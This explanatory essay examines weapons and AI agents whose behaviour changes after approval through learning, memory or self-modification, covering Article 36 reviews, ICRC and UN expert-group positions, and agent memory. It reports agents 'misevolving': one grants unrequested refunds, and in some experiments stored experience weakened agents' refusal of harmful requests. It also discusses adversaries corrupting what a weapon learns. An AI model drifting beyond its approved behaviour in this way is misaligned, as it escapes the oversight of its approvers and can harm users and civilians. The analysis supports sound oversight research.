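# Weapons and AI agents that change after approval through learning or memory

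## How an approved system can change: learning, memory and self-modification

Armed forces review new weapons before fielding them, and AI companies test new models before releasing them. Relying on these checks for months or years means assuming that the system has not changed since. That assumption fails for systems that learn from events after deployment, store notes that guide their later actions, or rewrite parts of their own software.

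Suppose an army approves a targeting system after a year of trials, and the system keeps learning in the field. Each engagement slightly changes the pattern of heat and shape that it treats as an enemy vehicle. By the third month it strikes vehicles it would have passed over in the trials, though nobody decided that it should. Now suppose a company has an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, handle its email, forms and small payments. The model has not changed since its developer tested it, but the agent has kept notes on its work for six months and consults them before each task, so it too does things it did not do at release. Can the decision people made before deployment still count as human control over either system?

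Approval is the formal decision to let a system into use. For a weapon, this means its legal review and the decision to field it; for an AI model or agent, it means the developer's decision to release it. A system is frozen if its learned parameters (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and stored experience stay as they were at approval unless people change them. Learning in use is a change in a system's behaviour that comes from its own experience after deployment. Engineers and lawyers also call it online learning, in situ learning or self-learning. The office agent's model is frozen, but the agent as a whole is not, because its stored experience keeps growing.

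### What an approval examines

A weapon's legal review is a state's check of whether it could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the Protocol's parties to carry out this review during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon. They must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds them.

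The article prescribes no procedure, but a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers some guidance. Under the guide, reviewers should examine the weapon's technical description, its intended targets and how forces will use it, because a weapon can pass review for one use and fail for another. They need to judge only its normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. They can attach conditions to an approval, which then become part of the rules of engagement. The duty to review also covers weapons modified after an earlier review.

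Expected use is the hardest part of a review when the system learns. A reviewer can test how a weapon picks out vehicles today, but can only forecast what it will pick out after three months of combat, because that depends on what it learns during those months.

A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would require a senior Pentagon official to verify, before prototyping or formal development, that a design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a reason for such early checks. It treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators cannot repair, and argues that after fielding "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". This claim is persuasive for a frozen system but doubtful for one that learns in use, because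 part of what determines that system's behaviour arrives only after fielding.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that human control over such a weapon requires its users to assess at activation whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. It says they can do so only under strict mission parameters (limits on such things as target types, area and duration), and that they should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

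Unlike weapons, AI agents usually reach the market on the developer's own decision, and the evidence behind that decision often concerns the model alone. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found agent-specific system cards for only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. System cards are the documents in which developers report safety tests. They argue that safety-critical behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. The developer may therefore not have tested how an agent's memory affects its behaviour, even before the agent is released and begins to store anything.

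### Updates, self-made changes and a changing world

A system can change in quite different ways. Engineers may update it by collecting data, training new parameters, testing the result and installing it. The update may change the system's behaviour a great deal, but a person decides on it before it takes effect, so there is an obvious time to ask for a new approval.

A system may also change itself. The office agent writes a note in the evening and acts on it the next morning, without anyone deciding anything in between. Self-modification is the usual term for a system altering its own weights (parameters), tools, code or workflow.

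A system's performance can also change when its surroundings change, even if the system itself does not. If an image classifier that learned to recognise tanks in desert photographs is sent to a country covered in snow, its error rate will differ from the one the reviewers saw, although its parameters are the same. Supervised learning, the common method in which a model learns from labelled examples, assumes that the examples represent the place of deployment. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* observes that this assumption rarely holds in defence. Much of the appeal of learning in use is that a weapon that adapted to the snow might make fewer mistakes there than one that could not.

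Real cases can combine these kinds of change. When a customer connects a new tool to an agent, a person has changed the system, but not the person who approved it. This is easy to do, since 20 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting tools to agents. An update can also come to resemble a change the system makes to itself if the human step becomes a formality. Control depends on whether someone with the authority to refuse a change looked at it before it took effect.

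### How an agent changes while its model stays frozen

A language model turns input text into output text, and after training its parameters fix how it does so. An agent with persistent memory adds a store of records that it keeps from one task to the next. Before the model responds, a retrieval step searches the store and places whatever it finds in the model's input. Leaving aside the randomness with which models usually pick their words, the arrangement is:

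response = M(x, R(x, mem))

Here M is the model, x is the request, mem is everything in the store, and R is the retrieval step, which selects the records that seem relevant to x. On release day, mem is empty or holds only what people put there. Six months later, it has become mem′. The same request x now yields M(x, R(x, mem′)), which can be a different response even though M's parameters have not changed. This is intended, because memory is useful only if it can change responses.

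*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that comes to associate refunds with good ratings and starts to offer refunds that nobody requested. The following version adds invented details and uses one note to show the steps.

Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel, an AI agent grants a refund, and the customer leaves five stars. The agent then writes a note: "late delivery, gave refund, customer very satisfied." The note is accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should keep it. *Agent memory*, an overview from the industry body Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that someone who picks the programming language Python for one prototype has not declared a lasting preference for it.

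The note is then saved, perhaps in a text file or database. If the agent's inference from a single case is recorded as such, a later reader can discount it. But if the note is in the same file as the refund policy that a manager wrote, and nothing distinguishes the two, a later reader can treat the agent's observation as a rule.

Weeks later, another customer asks where a parcel is. The retrieval step looks for records with a similar meaning and finds the note, because it is also about a late delivery. This customer wants a tracking number and has not mentioned money, but the system still adds the note to the model's input alongside the company's instructions.

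The model now receives a request about a late parcel, along with a record that a refund pleased the customer in a similar case. It offers a refund. The customer is pleased, and the agent writes a second note recording the same result.

Nothing in this chain malfunctioned. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, attributes the problem to confusing permission to store something with authority to act on it. A system may be entitled to remember that a customer liked a refund, but not to treat that memory as a reason to pay the next one. According to the survey, the same content can be harmless as temporary context, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes such memories as "silently authoritative", meaning that a single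 interaction goes on shaping behaviour long after its original context has gone. Refunds are a mild case, but experiments by Shao and colleagues found that accumulated experience can also weaken an agent's refusal of harmful requests.

### Four routes and one update rule

Shao and colleagues divide an agent into four components, including memory. Experience can alter the agent's behaviour through any of them.

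The model changes when the agent trains itself. In Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting coding tasks and solving them, and learns from the results. Another method, SEAgent, identifies the steps at which a computer-using agent recently failed and generates harder tasks around them. Memory changes when the agent stores past attempts, or general strategies distilled from them, and retrieves them for new tasks. Tools change when the agent writes a small program during one task and keeps it for the next, or adopts code from a public repository. The workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of labour among cooperating agents, changes when the system searches for a better arrangement. The AFlow framework does this by writing workflows as code, running variants and using the scores to guide its search.

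One rule covers all four routes:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ (theta) stands for the agent's components before a task, namely its model, memory, tools and workflow. τ (tau) is the trajectory, the full sequence of situations the agent faced and the actions it took in them. The feedback, r, may come from outside, like the customer's five stars, or from the agent's own assessment of its work. The function f turns θ, τ and r into θ′, the components the agent has for the next task. In the refund story, f changed only the memory.

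The rule then applies again, to the agent it has just produced. Reviewers examined θ₀, the components at the start. After a thousand tasks the agent is θ₁₀₀₀, which depends on each of those tasks, on the feedback to each, and often on their order. Two copies that start out identical can come to behave differently because one worked in sales and the other in complaints. Designers usually build f to raise the agent's total score over many tasks, and the score typically measures performance. Unless they put safety into the score or into the procedure itself, nothing in the rule preserves it.

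Chen and colleagues divide f into several steps. A mechanism first proposes candidate changes. A selection step then picks one or none, based on how useful each candidate seems and whether it meets the conditions for authorisation. The last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen change. For the question of approval, this breakdown is more helpful than the compact formula because it shows that a person or a fixed rule could intervene between the proposal and the commitment. Chen and colleagues warn that at this point "utility does not authorize promotion", meaning that a change's success in one case is not permission to apply it everywhere.

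The survey also sorts agents by how far they can keep and revise information. A stateful agent keeps information across turns. An adaptive agent also revises that information based on experience. A self-evolving agent makes these revisions within its own running loop, where they affect what it does next. A program that only looks things up in a fixed library, however large, is outside the survey's main focus because it never writes its experience back to the library.

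### What fielded weapons and deployed agents do today

Weapons and office agents differ greatly in how they can change after approval. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use the autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of these weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Many use no AI. The ICRC notes in a separate explainer that air-defence systems generally run simple rule-based software, although it sees a trend towards more complex AI in autonomous weapons.

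The closest thing to a public example of a learning weapon is Aegis, the combat system that US Navy ships use to detect, track and engage threats. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) states that Aegis "learns from every mission" and describes the process. The Navy downloads mission data from the ship and sends them to the company's AI centre, where specialists analyse them with algorithms and produce updated weights files that help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. This work used to take weeks and now takes hours. By the definitions above, the process is mainly an update by people.

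Two details complicate that reading. The same page says the system continually improves through "built-in machine learning algorithms", but does not explain what, if anything, changes on board between updates, and a maker's promotional article is poor evidence on such a detail. The company and the Navy are also working to move the data processing onto the ship, aiming for near-real-time learning, and have already automated much of the testing. If both efforts succeed, the specialists now involved in producing new weights after a mission may have little left to decide. It is unclear from public sources whether any fielded weapon already changes its own targeting behaviour from experience. Armed forces rarely publish how their targeting software works, so the lack of public information is weak evidence either way.

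The position is clearer for agents, at least for memory. In July 2025, Virtualization Review's *Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank and the Industry Shift to Persistent Context* described persistent memory as an industry trend, with products from Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. It gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which wrote itself a "Navigation Guide" while playing Pokémon. The 2026 overview from AAIF lists several more. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads instructions that people write for it and keeps its own notes on patterns, corrections and preferences. The agent OpenClaw stores its memory in files. OpenAI offers developers conversation records that persist across sessions and devices, and ChatGPT has a memory organised around the user, as Serokell's *Design Patterns for Long-Term Memory in LLM-Powered Architectures* describes.

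The share of the world's agent traffic that uses such memories is harder to estimate. The online guide *Agent Memory Solutions* reports that calls to Mem0, a popular memory service, rose from 35 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 186 million in the third. This figure is second-hand, covers only one supplier, and is weak evidence of how many agents use the service or what work they do. Kasneci and Kasneci also describe persistent memory as increasingly common, but caution that research has not established how often the resulting failures occur in deployed systems.

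Self-training is much rarer outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues describe deployed language models as still largely static in October 2026, meaning that their parameters do not automatically change with new interactions. Changes to tools and workflows are somewhere in between. The best-documented agents that rebuild their own tools or workflows are research systems, such as those Shao and colleagues tested, but ordinary products already have the capabilities needed to do this. Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so it can write a small tool and reuse it days later.

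## The case for forbidding learning after activation

The simplest way to keep an approval accurate is to stop the system from changing. The ICRC makes the fullest argument for doing this with weapons. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its position paper on these weapons, first published in October 2025, it applies that standard to machine learning. It argues from duties that the law of war already places on attackers, and concludes that a weapon that learns during an attack is probably unlawful even without a new treaty.

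### From the duty to judge an attack to a ban on learning

International humanitarian law, which governs fighting, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and they must take precautions to reduce civilian harm. The ICRC holds that only people can carry out these duties. A machine can compare a shape with a stored pattern, but deciding whether the object is a military objective requires judging the situation. The people who planned the attack are responsible for that judgement.

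The user of an autonomous weapon cannot make that judgement about a particular target, because she does not choose one. The weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, a generalised description such as the shape, speed and infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC therefore wants her to judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee, such as refugees filling a road.

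Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards, so any judgement that the law reserves for people must be made before then. It finds support in an existing treaty on mines, under which several of the rules for attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If the attack begins at activation, the weapon that strikes has to be the same as the one the commander judged. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, a commander could argue that the relevant weapon is the one that exists at that moment, including whatever it has learned.

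A little notation shows what learning does to the commander's judgement. Let θ stand for the learned parameters of the weapon's target recognition, and S(θ) for all the sensor readings that would trigger a strike. Let E(A, T) be everything the sensors might meet in area A during period T. What the commander has to judge at activation is the overlap:

possible strikes = S(θ₀) ∩ E(A, T)

With a frozen weapon, S(θ₀) does not change, so the commander is unsure only about E and can reduce that uncertainty by choosing a smaller area or a shorter period. A weapon that learns replaces S(θ₀) with S(θ₁), then S(θ₂), and each new set depends on what the weapon has encountered. The commander's judgment was about the overlap between S(θ₀) and E, so it no longer applies once the weapon has changed.

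The ICRC concludes from this that learning during an attack "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate. Customary law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. Using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is, in the ICRC's phrase, "tantamount to blind firing", and the concern is greater when the weapon's functioning "can change after the commencement of an attack". If such learning does make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, strict mission parameters could not make it lawful, because the fault would lie in its design.

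Commanders have always worked with probabilities, but learning in use removes the stable basis for estimating them. An artillery crew can rely on the expected scatter of its shells, without knowing where each will land, because testers measured that scatter and one shell does not alter the next. The artillery comparison, which can be raised as an objection to a ban, therefore supports the ICRC's case against learning. The ICRC considers a similar problem with swarms, groups of machines whose joint behaviour can be predicted only as a probability distribution, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could anticipate their effects.

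The argument is weaker where it assumes that a weapon whose functioning can change will behave unpredictably. A weapon that learned only to correct for dust on its lens would change after activation, yet a commander could still foresee every strike. Strictly, the argument supports forbidding only learning whose results people cannot foresee. A ban on all learning requires the further premise that nobody can reliably tell harmless learning from dangerous learning before activation. That premise is plausible for large neural networks, because engineers usually cannot tell how a small change in the parameters will affect recognition. It is less plausible for a single correction factor with a fixed range.

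The argument about timing also misses much of the learning that happens in use. A weapon might retrain overnight on the day's recordings and then stay the same until the next night. The commander who activates it at dawn is judging the version that will strike, so the argument does not apply. But she does not know what the weapon now does, because the legal reviewers examined an older version. The ICRC's worry about opacity covers this case, because it applies at the legal review as well as at the time of use. The remedy, however, could be a test after each retraining and before activation, instead of a ban.

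The ICRC wants the rule now because, it argues, some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon. It cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the later protocol on blinding lasers. Since there is no clear public evidence that any fielded weapon changes its own targeting from experience, states would give up little that they already have. The precedents are imperfect, because an inspector can examine a bullet or a laser, whereas learning may be a software setting that an operator can switch back on.

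### China's criterion of "evolution"

Among the major military powers, China has come closest to naming learning itself as the problem. In a 2018 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution". China used "evolution" to mean that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and described the unacceptable ones with essentially the same list.

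The criterion is very narrow because, on the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet it. The targeting system that by its third month strikes vehicles it would have passed over in trials has certainly learned, but it doesn't meet the criterion because its operators can still switch it off. It might not even count as having evolved, since it does the same job as before and has only changed what it classifies as an enemy vehicle.

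Human expectations are also a poor standard, because a developer who announced in advance that a weapon would improve in unspecified ways could say that nothing it did later exceeded them. And because the list includes indiscriminate effect, any weapon that meets the whole list would already be unlawful even if it never learned. The word "evolution" therefore adds almost nothing to what the law forbids, although it does show that a major power sees open-ended learning as a mark of an unacceptable weapon.

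### What the UN expert group wrote

These arguments come up in discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted "elements" for a possible international instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, includes a clause under which states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause lists "real-time machine learning" as one way such a change might happen.

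The wording of this clause limits its reach. "Should" makes it a recommendation. It protects only the mission parameters, and it allows changes to them that are not significant. It also allows significant changes if there is human intervention, without specifying who must intervene or how much that person must understand. But "cannot" is strong, because it means the weapon should be technically unable to make the change. Telling operators to watch for the change would not be enough.

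A broader rule in the same draft prohibits using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is close to the ICRC's argument, but the ICRC wants to ban weapons based on their design, while the draft's rule depends on the circumstances of each use. A weapon that learns might therefore be lawful under the draft against warships on an empty sea and unlawful near a port.

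By July 2026 the text had moved in the ICRC's direction. The December draft did not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable", but the July draft did, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. In that August paper, the ICRC urges states to keep the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also asks them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The paper never mentions machine learning, so the ICRC was evidently content to rely on the general requirement of predictability rather than ask for a specific rule on learning.

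One objection to the word "significantly" is that it sets a threshold without a measure. Suppose a weapon is allowed to widen its search area by 1 per cent after each mission. No single increase looks significant, but after 100 missions the area is 2.7 times as large. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 3 September that the revised draft now used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

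He made this remark while describing "mainly stylistic changes" to a subparagraph (d). The new word very probably applies to the clause on mission parameters, because Türkiye's statement the next day places that clause at a subparagraph (d), although the two transcripts number the main paragraph differently. Lawyers call a change "material" if it would affect a decision, whatever its size. The new word is an improvement if it leads reviewers to ask whether a commander would have judged the attack differently. It does not stop the search area from gradually expanding unless someone measures each change against the parameters that people originally set.

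The chair made other changes that bear on learning weapons. He removed a paragraph whose December version called for states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations and that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The chair kept paragraph 39 but added clarification, acknowledging that some delegations did not accept certain terms in it as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

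Türkiye stated its reading of the clause on 4 September, a few hours before the group finished. According to a United Nations transcript, it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including navigation and self-protection. It added that the text's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. This is a fair reading of the December wording, because a rule against altering the parameters does not determine what the weapon does within them.

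The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated states' progress but gave them enough to start negotiating a treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

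The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decided by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

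The clause on mission parameters is therefore not binding. It is material for a text whose legal force states have not yet decided. Meanwhile, the general prohibition on indiscriminate weapons applies to weapons that learn, as it does to all others, but states can still disagree about what it means for weapons that learn.

### Target recognition can change inside fixed mission parameters

Even a binding version of the clause might miss the most important change. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack tanks in a 10 km by 10 km area for six hours, with no more than four strikes. During the first two hours, the weapon learns that vehicles under camouflage netting are often tanks. It then begins to classify lorries under netting as tanks. The area, time limit, number of strikes and permitted target type have not changed. In the notation above, A and T are unchanged, but S(θ) has grown.

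On the natural reading of the clause, the mission parameter "tanks" stays the same when the weapon changes what it recognises as a tank. If "tanks" instead meant whatever the weapon recognises as a tank, changing the recognition would change the parameter, and the clause would forbid most learning that matters. The chair's remarks on another paragraph fit poorly with this second reading. Explaining the group's definition of an autonomous weapon on 4 September, he distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have chosen and a class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage". People set such a class, but the weapon decides what belongs to it.

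The ICRC's side has a better answer in other provisions of the text, which together would cover the netted lorries. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate applies to what the weapon strikes, whatever caused the change. The July draft also required the identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, which covers recognition directly. The December draft had already asked states to review later modifications that significantly affect those functions.

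However, each state will apply the "adequately predictable" standard to its own weapons, so a state that wants its weapons to learn in use can declare them predictable enough. A rule that target recognition must not change after activation is more definite, because engineers can build it into a weapon and reviewers can check it. If the ICRC's argument is right, it supports this rule, which would freeze the weapon's target recognition as well as its mission parameters.

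Such a rule would also need to define the weapon it applies to. The group's definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", a phrase that replaced "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, considers a network in which a sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes them and a weapon acts on the result. The components' roles may vary with the circumstances, so the combination that counts as the weapon system is not fixed in advance. Freezing a missile's software would then achieve little if the engine that feeds it targets kept learning.

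### A frozen weapon grows out of date

The most serious objection to forbidding learning is that a weapon's effects can change even if the weapon does not. An enemy who discovers how the weapon recognises targets will change how they look, perhaps by laying tyres over tanks. If the weapon recognises 90 out of 100 tanks at approval but only 50 once they are covered, it has lost much of its value to the army. But the army has not broken the law, because missing a tank does not harm civilians.

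A weapon that cannot learn can also become more dangerous to civilians as its surroundings change. Suppose that at approval a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank, and that 5,000 such vehicles pass through its area during its period of use. The expected number of mistaken detections is 0.5. If farmers then fit metal frames to their tractors as protection against drones, and the error rate rises to one in 1,000, the expected number becomes 5, even though the software has not changed. A weapon that learned to recognise the frames might avoid most of these mistakes. In such a case, forbidding learning does not preserve the behaviour for which people approved the weapon.

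The ICRC's conditions for using autonomous weapons would reduce the risk that a weapon unable to learn goes out of date. Users must allow for foreseeable changes in the surroundings, which have little time to change during a mission of a few hours. The ICRC would limit these weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A warship would usually meet that condition, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by noon. The ICRC would also require a human supervisor who can switch the weapon off. If people notice that the error rate has risen, they can withdraw the weapon, retrain it and review it again. On this view, people should correct an out-of-date weapon rather than let it correct itself.

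Another reply to the objection is that an enemy can corrupt what a weapon learns. The ICRC notes that war makes autonomous weapons less reliable than peacetime use would suggest, because opponents hack, spoof and deceive them. If a weapon learns on the battlefield, these opponents supply part of its training. They could show it decoys until it ignored real tanks, or teach it to associate some harmless object with danger. An enemy can also fool a weapon that cannot learn after activation, and can repeat the trick until somebody updates the weapon, but cannot use the trick to teach it a new set of targets.

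How far this reply holds depends on the mission. For an air-defence gun on a ship, with a crew beside it and engineers at the next port, it seems sufficient to me, judging by how forces use such guns today.

The case for forbidding learning after activation is weaker for a weapon that spends weeks out of contact, under the sea or behind enemy jamming, where nobody can notice that it has become outdated or send it an update. The ICRC answers that nobody should leave an autonomous weapon active for that long. This position is consistent, but it would require militaries to give up the missions for which they most want autonomy. Russia, for example, told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that attacks cause.

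### The same rule for AI agents

For an AI agent, the equivalent rule would fix the model's parameters and, at the end of each task, wipe everything the agent had stored for itself, including any tools it wrote and any changes to its workflow. In terms of the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), f would return the original θ₀ after every task, whatever had happened. People could still alter the agent, but otherwise it would start its thousandth task with the same components its developer tested.

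A ban on learning after activation would stop the agent in the refund story from saving its note. When the second customer asked about a late parcel, the retrieval step would find only the refund policy that a manager wrote, and the customer would get a tracking number. Tests from before release would also stay useful for longer, though not indefinitely, because websites, customers and connected tools keep changing around the agent, just as tractors do around a weapon.

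The rule is hard to define because an agent can pick up its own past behaviour and repeat it even if the product has no memory feature. An office agent that reads the company's mailbox will find its own earlier replies there, including the one that offered a refund. A programming agent will find the files it wrote last week. A strict version of the rule would have to hide the agent's own work from it, which would make many jobs impossible. Long tasks raise a similar problem, since an agent on a week-long task can gather a week of experience before anything is wiped.

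Forbidding learning makes an agent less useful mostly because the agent has to repeat work. Suppose a supplier's order form rejects dates unless the day comes first, and an agent without memory needs five minutes to find this out each time. At 20 orders a day, it would spend more than 400 hours in a working year on this one problem. An employee could prevent that by adding a line to the agent's instructions, which the rule allows, but someone has to notice the problem first. A private user who wants an assistant to remember a nut allergy or a preferred airline would have to write the instructions themselves or repeat the information with every request.

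The ICRC's argument for banning learning in weapons rests on a legal duty to judge every possible strike before activation, and on the fact that nobody can reverse a strike. The user of an office agent has no comparable duty to foresee each email, and a company can usually correct a mistaken refund. A ban on memory therefore makes most sense for agents whose errors are hard to undo, such as one that can delete records or send large payments, and least sense for an assistant whose main value is knowing its user.

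## The case for approving a range of change in advance

A ban on learning after activation makes no distinction between a weapon that corrects for dust on its lens and one that changes what it classifies as a tank. Reviewers could instead decide which changes they would accept and approve those along with the system, so that people would already have agreed to any learning within that range.

*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), a law article from Georgetown University, argues for a similar approach. It rejects the principle of "the more control, the better" because learning weapons might reduce casualties, and it looks for safeguards that would keep such weapons lawful.

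### What the approval has to cover

Let a behaviour be a situation together with what the system does in it. Firing at a tank in open desert and firing at the same tank beside a school are then two different behaviours. Let R be every behaviour that the system could come to show through learning while the approval lasts, and let L be every behaviour that the approval allows. The approval covers the changing system if

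R ⊆ L

Everything the system could learn to do must fall within L, the set of things it is allowed to do. The notation is specific to this reference. For a weapon, L cannot include anything the law of war prohibits, and a state may restrict it further.

A frozen weapon must meet the same condition, but its R contains only what it would already do in each situation. Learning adds behaviours to R that no tester has seen. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide which of these belong in L, and a reason to believe that the system will not learn the others.

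### Optimising and modifying

Legal scholars who study weapons reviews have proposed a way to decide which learned behaviours an approval covers. They distinguish optimising behaviour, which means getting better at reaching a fixed goal, from modifying it, which means changing it more extensively. Their example is a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets.

Suppose this weapon fires at an enemy lorry crossing its view at 10 metres per second, and the round takes two seconds to arrive. A shot aimed straight at the lorry lands 20 metres behind it. After several misses, the weapon learns to aim 20 metres ahead, and to adjust that distance for faster or more distant targets. Its task is the same, and fewer rounds miss. This counts as optimising, so the weapon does not need another legal review.

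Suppose the weapon hits vehicles more often when they are standing still, and lorries tend to stop at a crossroads where people wait for buses. The weapon learns to hold its fire until the lorries get there. Its task is still to locate and shoot, and its hit rate has gone up, so the fixed goal alone would not rule this out. The scholars rule it out by also requiring that an improvement not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. The weapon may not learn to fire closer to civilians than its original reviewers envisaged, even if that would destroy more targets. A change that raises the risk to civilians, or creates a new kind of risk, needs a fresh review, because someone must ask again whether the state is taking all feasible precautions.

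The distinction depends almost entirely on whether the risk to civilians stays within what the reviewers accepted, since nearly any behavior a weapon learns could be described as a better way of hitting targets.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches a similar position from the treaty's wording. Article 36 requires states to review "new" weapons. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new only through a material change, so the law does not require states to review AI weapons continuously. For example, software that defended a state's own networks needs another review if it now pursues attackers into their networks, but a drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel does not need one.

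Buchan's examples are easy to judge because engineers made the changes and knew what they were. When a weapon changes itself, someone has to find out what changed before asking whether the change is material. Buchan accepts that learning systems may develop unlawful behaviour, and suggests that reviewers impose strict conditions, such as allowing the weapon only in stable and predictable surroundings. Such conditions limit what the weapon can learn by limiting the situations it encounters.

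### Learning that can only rule targets out

The weapons lawyer William Boothby considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people more reliably, but unacceptable for it to loosen limits that people set in advance to reflect the law on targeting. For learning between these extremes, he wants tests to establish how the weapon's learning is limited and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

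Engineers could build this asymmetry into a weapon by giving it two target recognisers. One is the version that reviewers approved, with parameters θ₀ that never change. The other starts as a copy and learns, so that after t rounds of learning its parameters are θₜ. The weapon may strike only what both of them accept as a target. With S for what a recogniser accepts and E for what the sensors might meet, as before:

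possible strikes = S(θ₀) ∩ S(θₜ) ∩ E(A, T) ⊆ S(θ₀) ∩ E(A, T)

The expression on the right is the set of strikes the commander had to judge when activating a frozen weapon. The learning recogniser can remove strikes from that set but cannot add any, so nobody has to predict what it will learn.

This design would help with the tractors that farmers had fitted with metal frames, which a frozen weapon was expected to mistake for tanks five times during a mission. The expected number would fall to one if the learning recogniser learned to avoid four out of five of these mistakes, and would stay at five if it learned nothing useful.

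A rule that lets weapons learn only to rule targets out would not help with tanks hidden under tyres. The approved recogniser does not identify them as targets, so the weapon could never learn to strike them. To keep up with enemy disguises, weapons need to add targets, and adding the wrong one can kill civilians. Ruling targets out is not always safe either. An air-defence gun that learned to ignore a certain type of missile would comply with the rule but fail to protect the people behind it.

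Without the fixed recogniser, it can be hard to tell whether learning has made a weapon safer or more dangerous. A weapon might improve from recognising 95 per cent of civilians to recognising 98 per cent, while its rate for farm workers in drab clothing fell from 95 per cent to 80. It would then be better at detecting protected people on average but more dangerous to those farm workers.

### Limits on what the system does

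The main objection to approving a range is that nobody can list everything a weapon will encounter on a battlefield. To predict R, reviewers would have to anticipate each event that might cause the weapon to learn and work out how complicated software would respond to it. An enemy would cause some of those events and try to make them unexpected. The same legal scholars doubt that reviewers could do this except for the most tightly constrained learning systems.

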